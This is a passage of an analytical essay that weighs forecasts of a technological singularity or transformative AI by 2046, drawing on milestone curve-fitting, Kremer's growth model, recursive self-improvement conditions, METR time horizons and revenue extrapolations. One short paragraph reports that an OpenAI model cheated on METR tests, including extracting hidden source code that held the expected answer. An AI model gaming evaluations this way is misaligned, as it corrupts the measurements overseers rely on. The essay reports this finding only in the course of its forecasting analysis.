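The two curves give very different forecasts, but Modis finds that they fit the past about equally well, because an S-curve looks much like an exponential until it nears its halfway point. They differ clearly only at the most recent gap, from 1950 to 1995. That gap is 45 years, barely shorter than the 50-year gap before it, while the exponential curve predicts one about half as long. The case for a turning point therefore depends heavily on a single gap between two clusters of events whose dates are rather arbitrary.

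Modis argues that events have since decided between the exponential and the S-curve. The exponential predicted five new milestones by 2021, and he says none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy came. He is judging his own forecast, and Turchin would count the rise of neural networks. Still, only a very generous standard would yield five. This is good evidence against the exponential, but it doesn't particularly favour the S-curve. If the gaps between milestones had stopped shrinking and stayed at 45 years, the next one would not be due until 2040.

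Modis also gives a theoretical reason to expect a decline. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture is easy to describe at the start, when the two are separate, and at the end, when they are fully mixed. It is most complex in between. He expects complexity in the world to rise and fall in the same way. But the coffee result applies to a closed system, and Modis describes the world of his milestones as an open one. Even if the analogy holds, it doesn't show that the peak is now.

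His forecast is partly compatible with the twenty-year claim. He suggests that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, bioengineering and other fields. He assumes that milestones are equally important, so this cluster would be as important as the industrial revolution, which is roughly what the definition of transformative AI requires. But it wouldn't lead to runaway change, because the next milestone would be 45 years later.

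### The date of 2106

Earlier, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, by Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev, gave a date in the early 22nd century. It lists only changes in technology, starting 40,000 years ago, and divides history into four long cycles, based on hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and science and self-regulating systems. Each cycle has six phases, and the start of each phase counts as a milestone.

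When they fitted a hyperbola to the phases that had already ended, they got a date of 2018, with an R² of 0.98. That was close to the time of writing, and they didn't accept it as a forecast. The latest completed phase, from 1955 to 1995, had lasted 40 years, compared with 26 for the one before, so the phases had started to get longer. They regarded this as the kind of temporary slowdown their theory predicts.

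They then noticed that a given phase takes up a similar share of each cycle. The first phase, for example, takes about 30%. From these proportions they forecast that the next four phases would last 35, 25, 15 and 10 years. When they added these forecasts to the data and refitted the hyperbola, the end date moved from 2018 to 2106 and R² stayed at 0.98.

The 88-year difference comes entirely from four gaps that nobody has observed. The later date follows if their theory of cycles is right, but the fit isn't evidence for the theory, because they used the theory to generate the data behind that date. More specifically, for the next twenty years, they expect technological growth to pick up again from the 2030s, led by medicine, with AI in a supporting role at most.

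### Whether recent events only seem more important

People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A historian in 2000 could easily treat the transistor and the internet as separate revolutions while grouping several thousand years of toolmaking into one. The Weber–Fechner law describes a similar effect in perception, where people respond to ratios more than to absolute differences. If the law is applied to time, the interval between 10 and 20 years ago feels as long as the one between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago. If someone chose events evenly spaced on that scale, the gaps between them would shrink by a constant factor toward the present, even if nothing had accelerated.

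If this were the whole explanation, the gaps would shrink to zero at the date when the author made the list. Several forecasts come close to this. Korotayev reports that Henry Adams, writing in 1909, got 1921 from one version of his calculation, and that in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko got 1981. Panov, who first presented his results in 2003, got 2004. The fit to completed technological phases, first published in 2020, gave 2018. But a second version of Adams's calculation gave 2025, and Turchin cites an estimate of 2040 that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made in 2006. Korotayev's refits end more than twenty years after Modis and Panov made their lists, though a curve that ends in 2000 fits Modis's dates almost as well.

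In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic series but maintains that real acceleration is the main explanation for the Modis–Kurzweil and Panov lists.

In a 2018 paper, Alexey Fomin calculated that world population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's human-era milestones and the next, while the gaps between milestones shrank by a similar factor. The idea feedback loop predicts this, since 2.7 times as many people should reach the next breakthrough 2.7 times as fast. Fomin's calculation is a possible independent check because population doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which events matter.

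The check is weaker than it looks. On a hyperbolic population curve, population is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve's end date. Any list whose gaps shrink 2.7-fold towards roughly the same date will therefore show population growing 2.7-fold between events, whether whoever compiled it chose the events well or just remembered the recent ones better. Fomin's result confirms that population growth accelerated, but it can't show that Panov's milestones are free of bias. It also doesn't cover the billions of years before there were people. Population stopped following the hyperbola in the early 1970s, so the feedback that supposedly drives the pattern had already weakened before the last events on either list.

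Output and population both grew much faster after 1800 than before, so the acceleration is not just a product of recency bias. The bias is a bigger problem for the date, which depends on the events where the bias is likely to be strongest. In the abstract of a 2025 article, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, which is far more confidence than the milestone fits can justify.

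## Testing the assumption that AI will restart the acceleration

A fitted curve or a list of milestones can point to a break by 2046, but neither is a reason to think AI will cause it. The usual argument for AI as the cause is that the idea feedback loop drove the past acceleration until birth rates fell, and that AI could restore the loop.

### Kremer's two equations

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built the loop from one equation for population and one for technology. In his model, output depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

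output = A·p^α

Since α is less than 1, each extra person adds less output than the last. Kremer assumed that population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. Population therefore settles where income is exactly at subsistence, which he wrote as ȳ:

**p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))**

Better technology then increases the population without making people richer. If land's share of output, 1 − α, is a third (Kremer thought this a generous estimate), the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

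For technology, he assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that anyone can use an invention once it exists. With g as the inventiveness of each person,

**growth rate of A = g·p**

Together, the two give a population growth rate of g·p/(1 − α), which is proportional to population. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the curve that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted.

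The technology equation assumes that progress never gets harder. Kremer also tried a more general version from the economist Charles Jones, in which A increases each year by g·p·A^φ. Setting φ to 1 gives the original equation. If φ is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so percentage growth gets harder as technology improves. Growth still accelerates, with B at about 2/3, because each improvement feeds more inventors, who more than make up for the extra difficulty.

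### The isolated societies

The early population figures are too unreliable to test this model well, so Kremer looked for evidence that depended on them less. When the ice melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas almost completely cut several parts of the world off from one another. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, so their technology should have advanced faster.

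| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference, the chance of this exact order would be one in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

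This comparison is probably better evidence for the loop than the ancient population series. But it covers only five regions, and they differed in other ways, such as the plants and animals available for farming. Population density also doesn't clearly separate Tasmania from Australia, which Kremer attributes to Australia's deserts.

The model partly answers Garfinkel's question about why China didn't industrialise before Britain. Kremer expected population size to matter only between societies that don't share technology. Once ideas spread, even slowly, a country can use what everyone else has invented. He gave the example of Belgium, which was far richer than Zaire despite having fewer people. He also allowed for the possibility that institutions make people more inventive in some places than in others.

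### How AI could repair the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to technology, but real families can have only so many children. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose, and the demographic transition ended the feedback loop between technology and population. Population growth fell below Kremer's trend because people were richer, whereas earlier dips had come from wars and epidemics.

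Under Jones's equation, technological growth would not accelerate after the break if the number of inventors either grew at a constant rate or stopped rising. If the number grew at n a year, technology's growth rate would settle at n/(1 − φ), which is 2% a year if, for example, n is 1% and φ is 0.5. If the number stopped rising, technology's growth rate would fall toward zero.

Industrial machines didn't restore the loop, because a steam engine can replace muscle but can't invent anything. If AI could do research, a company could add researchers by buying more computers, without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

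Davidson made a broader version of this argument in his 2021 report, which assessed whether GWP growth could exceed 30% a year by 2100. He argued that rising output increased all three inputs to production (labour, capital and technology) until it no longer led to more labour.

If an economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, because the same people have to operate twice as much equipment. If the new machines can also do the workers' jobs, output doubles. With some better ideas as well, it more than doubles, which allows an even larger expansion next time. Growth could therefore accelerate even if AI never made research faster, as long as machines could do nearly all the work and people kept having new ideas.

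### The condition for acceleration

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. But AI could do all the research on AI and still make slower and slower progress if ideas became harder to find quickly enough. A simple idea-production equation shows where the line is:

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and R is research effort. The equation omits a constant that sets the units. λ measures the returns to effort. At λ = 1, doubling effort doubles progress, and λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and equals 1 − φ in Jones's equation.

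Suppose AI running on a fixed number of computers does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if **λ is greater than β**. The table shows made-up cases in which the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| λ | β | Second doubling (years) | Ten doublings (years) |
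|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 30 |

In the top row, software efficiency would reach infinity after 5.3 years if no other limit applied. In the bottom row, progress keeps slowing, though software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 30 years.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used a model of this kind to estimate when the singularity would occur. He measured AI by processor speed, which he assumed doubles every 18 months, and supposed that humans were 100 times ahead. In the model, AI catches up after 10 years, takes over its own development, and reaches infinity 2.2 years later. Changing the assumed human lead by a factor of ten moves the date by only five years.

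The final 2.2 years depend on Kendiukhov's assumption that B = 1. With the same starting growth rate, B = 0.1 would stretch them to about 22 years. He acknowledged that past growth can't show which value is right, because every value fits the period before AI takes over.

The simple equation leaves out the people, experiments and data that AI research also needs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general condition by multiplying together the strengths of the links in the feedback loop. If better algorithms make AI more capable, but more capable AI barely helps to find new algorithms, the product is small and the acceleration dies out.

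### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the idea that AI's intelligence will keep accelerating until it exceeds ours by roughly as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. He thinks the growth assumptions behind this idea are far too strong. In one model he discusses, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad sets aside weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. A jump to 10% or 30% growth seems to be one of these, so his conclusion could be right and a phase shift could still happen.

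Some of Thorstad's reasons apply to both. Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI researchers would face this too, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

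Thorstad seems right about that, but the size of the effect matters, and his chip example is less discouraging than it looks. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled about 21 times over that period. An 18-fold fall in productivity then means that each doubling made the next only about 14% harder, or β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. If research effort had doubled along with chip density, it would have easily outweighed the rising difficulty. Drug research looks much worse. Thorstad acknowledges that defenders of explosive growth often include falling research productivity in their models, so the dispute is about whether AI research is more like chip research or drug research.

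Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Thorstad invites defenders to suggest a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, although longer tasks don't necessarily mean proportionally more intelligence.

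Thorstad's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of improvement.

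### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Some tasks may resist automation. Thorstad notes that if AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of limit to produce growth spurts. For instance, AI might be very good at making existing code run faster, but code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast.

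The reply is that a tenfold speedup is still large, and that the remaining tenth may shrink as AI improves. If it shrank to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. This is a good defense of a phase shift, but not of unlimited acceleration, which requires AI to overcome every bottleneck.

Experiments are a more concrete limit, since they need chips and electricity. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. If AI companies had many more AI researchers but the same number of chips, the researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for scarce computing, but their findings were inconclusive.

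Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be of much use. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms make no difference until training compute increases.

But the amount of computing can grow. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. This economic loop could in principle sustain acceleration without automated research. It is slower, because companies have to build power stations and data centres, and it depends on public consent. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Delays of a few years matter much less to a forecast for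 2046 than to one for 2029, but money or electricity could still run out.

Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the GWP forecast, because employers may not use AI for a job even when it can do it. Yotzov and colleagues (2026), whose survey Cunningham and colleagues cite, asked more than 5,000 executives about AI. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years.

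An AI company can use its own models as soon as they are ready, so AI could start to speed up AI research before other firms adopt it. But GWP growth depends on those other firms. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, rapid acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities such as software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than across the whole economy. AI could therefore become much better at improving AI while GWP kept growing at about 3%.

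### Whether the loop is closing

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to check whether AI research already meets the condition. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many AI tests, and used three numbers:

- Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the people and chips used for research. Doubling research effort has therefore gone with about a doubling of efficiency.
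- Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points.
- The last number is how much each extra point increases research effort, which nobody has measured well.

To sustain the acceleration, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. Meeting the condition over the whole period would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration isn't yet self-sustaining but that the feedback is getting stronger.

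I would not put much weight on the gap between 9% and 15%.

They describe their estimate as very rough, and both numbers could easily change. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress they list would put the threshold below 9%. The table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
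|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | about 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | about 15% |
| 3.5-fold | about 13% |
| 10-fold | about 7% |

The 9% is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research group that tests AI models, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point. But the recent rate can be higher than the 16-point average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have added about 17%, which is above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

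In a METR (2026) note about the paper, Cunningham and a co-author call the effect of capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

Developers' own measurements mostly point towards a stronger loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues report several figures from the companies:

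- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- At OpenAI, the share of research computing that went on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

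The comparison of research decisions is the most relevant of these, because choosing what to try is a part of research that AI might have been slow to learn. The amount of code is weaker evidence, because more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries. The 100-fold increase shows that OpenAI is using far more AI, but not how much research that use produces, and the starting share may have been tiny.

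A test outside the companies gave a less impressive result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports that METR had six AI models try to improve on a version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but automated researchers would face the same difficulty in any mature field of research.

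Fast progress doesn't show that the self-improvement loop has closed. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares the loop to an epidemic whose reproduction number is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI if the number is above 1, and the effect dies away if it is below 1. More money and chips can speed up progress without changing this number. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and it can fall back below 1 as research gets harder.

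In Burtsev's model, companies can pass the threshold together even if none of them would alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one leads to another 0.4 at the other. The combined number is 1.1, so improvements compound across the two companies. Measurements from a single company could therefore miss an acceleration in the industry. Its speed would still depend on how long each generation takes to develop. At 1.1 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain would grow by at most 10% every six months and take more than three and a half years to double.

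## Extrapolating AI's own trends to a threshold

A second family of forecasts sets aside the long record of population and output and starts from a short, precise series on AI itself. The forecaster chooses a level that would count as transformative and works out when the series will reach it. If the series doubles at a steady pace, the sum is

**years to the threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current level)**

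Unlike Roodman's model, this method starts from what AI can do now, so it doesn't have to assume that the idea feedback loop is already back. Its weak point is the threshold, because nobody knows how high AI would have to score on a test to be able to transform the economy.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives an AI model six attempts at each of the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

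The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model usually finishes several times faster than a person. It also doesn't have an even chance on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

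*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 89 days since 2024. Most later estimates are around four months.

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. This surprised even Cotra, who works at METR, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

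So far the faster pace has continued. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every seven months from there gives about 10 hours by September 2026, and doubling every four months gives about 35 hours. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that METR's newest chart puts the model's horizon at about a work week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a revised set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but they are much closer to the four-month trend.

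### From 12 hours to a work-year

Suppose a forecaster decides that AI becomes transformative when it can do a project that would take a full-time worker a year, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, AI reaches the threshold after 1.8 years, in late 2027. If each takes four months, it gets there in mid-2028, and if each takes 196 days, in early 2030.

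The threshold is a guess, so the table includes others. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, disagreed over the horizon an AI would need to replace expert programmers. One said a month and a half and the other said ten years, about eighty times as long.

| Threshold, in working time | Doublings from 12 hours | Years at 89 days each | Years at four months each | Years at 196 days each |
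|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 year | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 years | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 100 years | 14.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

Every date in the table falls before 2034. The starting figure also makes little difference. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and with four-month doublings, reaching a work-year would take 2.9 years from the bottom of that range and 1.6 years from the top.

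The horizon would take until 2046 to reach a work-year only if doublings took about 2.7 years on average, five times as long as the slowest estimate above. A forecaster who doubts the twenty-year claim therefore has to argue either that the trend will slow drastically or that crossing the threshold won't transform much, and there are decent arguments for both.

### What the calculation leaves out

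A 50% success rate is low for a year-long project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reproduces a version of the chart in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. METR put the same model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. Requiring 80% reliability therefore delays the threshold by at least two doublings, or about eight months at the recent pace.

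Requiring higher reliability would push the date back further. METR doesn't estimate a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. But if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the type of curve METR uses implies that the odds of success are inversely proportional to the length of the task. Odds of 99 to 1 then require tasks 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Raising its 99% horizon to 16 hours would take 6.6 doublings, or a little over two years at four months each.

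The gap between test tasks and jobs is harder to quantify. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that a computer can check. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new hire or freelancer could do it in two hours, but someone who already knew the project might do it much faster. AI also does substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

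The newest version of METR's chart adds longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. At four months per doubling, each factor of ten adds only about 13 months to the wait, if fields with shorter horizons improve at the same pace.

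AI companies have begun to publish figures from real work, and these show much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That puts the 50% horizon on real research at roughly two hours, whereas benchmarks suggested about a week. For 80% success, Naam estimates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmark-based estimates.

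Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. If so, that is a bigger problem for the forecast than the gap itself. But OpenAI's figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate had at least doubled in seven months.

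Going from two-hour tasks to tasks that take a work-year requires ten doublings. That takes a little over three years at four months per doubling and nearly six years at seven months. Starting instead from 16-minute tasks, the length AI completes with 80% success, requires about 13 doublings, so even at one doubling a year AI would reach a work-year in about 2039. Allowing for real work delays the date by several years, but on these numbers not past 2046 unless progress slows a lot.

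The crossing might not be observable. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Cotra explains that the set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

A work-year is seven doublings beyond 16 hours. The reliable record, which runs from a few seconds in 2020 up to 16 hours, covers about 14 doublings, so the forecast extends it by half. METR has since added longer tasks, but the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

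Cheating makes horizons even harder to extrapolate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts, so there was no robust figure to extrapolate.

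### Which curve to extend

METR extends the series as an exponential, because an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks the doublings will get faster. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

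In one version of the *AI 2027* forecast, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in spring 2025, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on) add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, which puts the blow-up date in early 2029. The curve is hyperbolic, with an acceleration exponent of about 0.15.

A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the code and published a long critique, pointing out that the date at which the curve went to infinity depended only on the first doubling time and the 10% cut in each successive doubling time. With a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the curve would still have crossed the threshold before the end of 2029. The forecasters gave this curve a weight of about 40% but hadn't allowed for any uncertainty in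 the 10%, though one of them added it in a later version.

The critic also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but for 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Later results haven't settled which shape is right. After a year, the *AI 2027* curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1.9 hours, not counting any speedup in research from AI. A plain exponential with the same starting point gives about 1.6 hours. Mythos Preview's horizon was 4 hours, longer than either. But a steady doubling time of three months also gives 4 hours, so this result isn't clear support for the accelerating curve.

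In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with the AI Futures model. The new model still extrapolates METR's horizons, but they grow with the resources that go into AI research, including computing power and AI's own contribution, rather than with time alone. Growth can therefore slow if companies run short of chips or money. The first milestone is an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Later stages cover the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

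With one forecaster's middle settings, the predicted date for automating coding moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. The group attributes most of the shift to better modelling, such as allowing for ideas getting harder to find, and less of it to new data. The forecast should therefore have wide error bars, since changes to the model can move it by years.

The shape of the curve still matters a great deal in the new model. Switching from an accelerating curve to an exponential moved another author's date from 2029 to 2034, and a reader who made a similar change on the model's public website got 2042. But with a doubling time of about four months, that author got 2030 even with the exponential. In an April 2026 update, the group put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, so the shape now matters less than whether the recent pace can last.

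There is good reason to think the four-month doubling pace might not last. From 2024, AI companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The same author suspected this explained the faster doublings. Companies can't keep expanding it at that rate once it takes up most of their training compute, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. A return to 196-day doublings would delay the work-year threshold by about a year and a half compared with the four-month pace.

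An S-shaped curve allows for a complete stop. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, added several S-curves together, one for each wave of AI research since 1950:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is how much wave i adds in total, mᵢ is the year when it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. They fitted this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems up to 2023. In their fit, the current wave grows fastest in about 2024 and fades between 2035 and 2040, unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They got similar dates from the number of AI papers, and concluded that the singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

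This is weak evidence about capability. A count of systems gives minor and major models equal weight, and companies could release fewer systems while each one became far more capable. The turning point also falls just after the data end, so Jin and colleagues estimated a slowdown they had not yet observed. METR avoids S-curves because tiny differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

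The conclusion is weaker still because a formula that grows without limit fitted the same counts almost as well as the sum of S-curves, which levels off. Jin and colleagues also tried a log-periodic power law, the kind of curve with shrinking waves that Johansen and Sornette used, which heads for a finite end date. It accounted for 99.95% of the variation, against 99.96% for the sum of S-curves. On a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the two were practically tied, at 168.9 and 168.6, although the S-curves had much smaller percentage errors.

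### Extrapolating economic impact instead

Forecasters who measure AI by what people pay for it tend to get later dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, or about 2045. Erdil, who also wrote the Metaculus essay on growth phases, was then at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. He was giving his own view, and many of his colleagues expected full automation sooner.

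His threshold is the total wages paid worldwide for work that can be done remotely. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and remote-capable jobs account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Extending this estimate to the world, while allowing for fewer such jobs in poorer countries, gives roughly $20 trillion. He extrapolated the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, to this threshold.

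Erdil calculated that this revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years at a constant percentage growth rate, but would take centuries if it kept rising by a constant amount, as it had since early 2023. He thought something in between was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling. If seven doublings remain and the first takes a year, all seven would take seven years without a slowdown and about 26 years with Erdil's.

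Erdil's precedent for a slowdown is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew ten times more slowly. Those who expect AI to avoid such a slowdown usually think it will soon speed up AI research. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that it would do so tenfold within a decade without much more computing power. He does expect explosive growth eventually, but only after AI has automated much of the economy.

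So far, the slowdown hasn't come. Nvidia reported $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter to July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. That is about $385 billion a year, 5.7 doublings short of $20 trillion. Revenue reaches that level in 2032 at one doubling a year, or in about 2042 if Erdil's 30% slowdown starts now. Brought up to date, his method gives a date inside the twenty-year window, but only by a few years.

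Nvidia's revenue is an odd measure of automation, though, because it counts what companies spend on chips in the hope that AI will pay off. Erdil estimated that in early 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per top-end chip's worth of computing, and that this figure hadn't risen since ChatGPT came out, even though models had become much better. If AI's earnings don't catch up with spending on chips, investors won't keep paying for them.

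Extrapolating AI companies' revenue gives a different date again. The AI Futures Project started from revenue of about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The group gave this calculation some weight but noted that earlier fast-growing technology industries had all levelled off.

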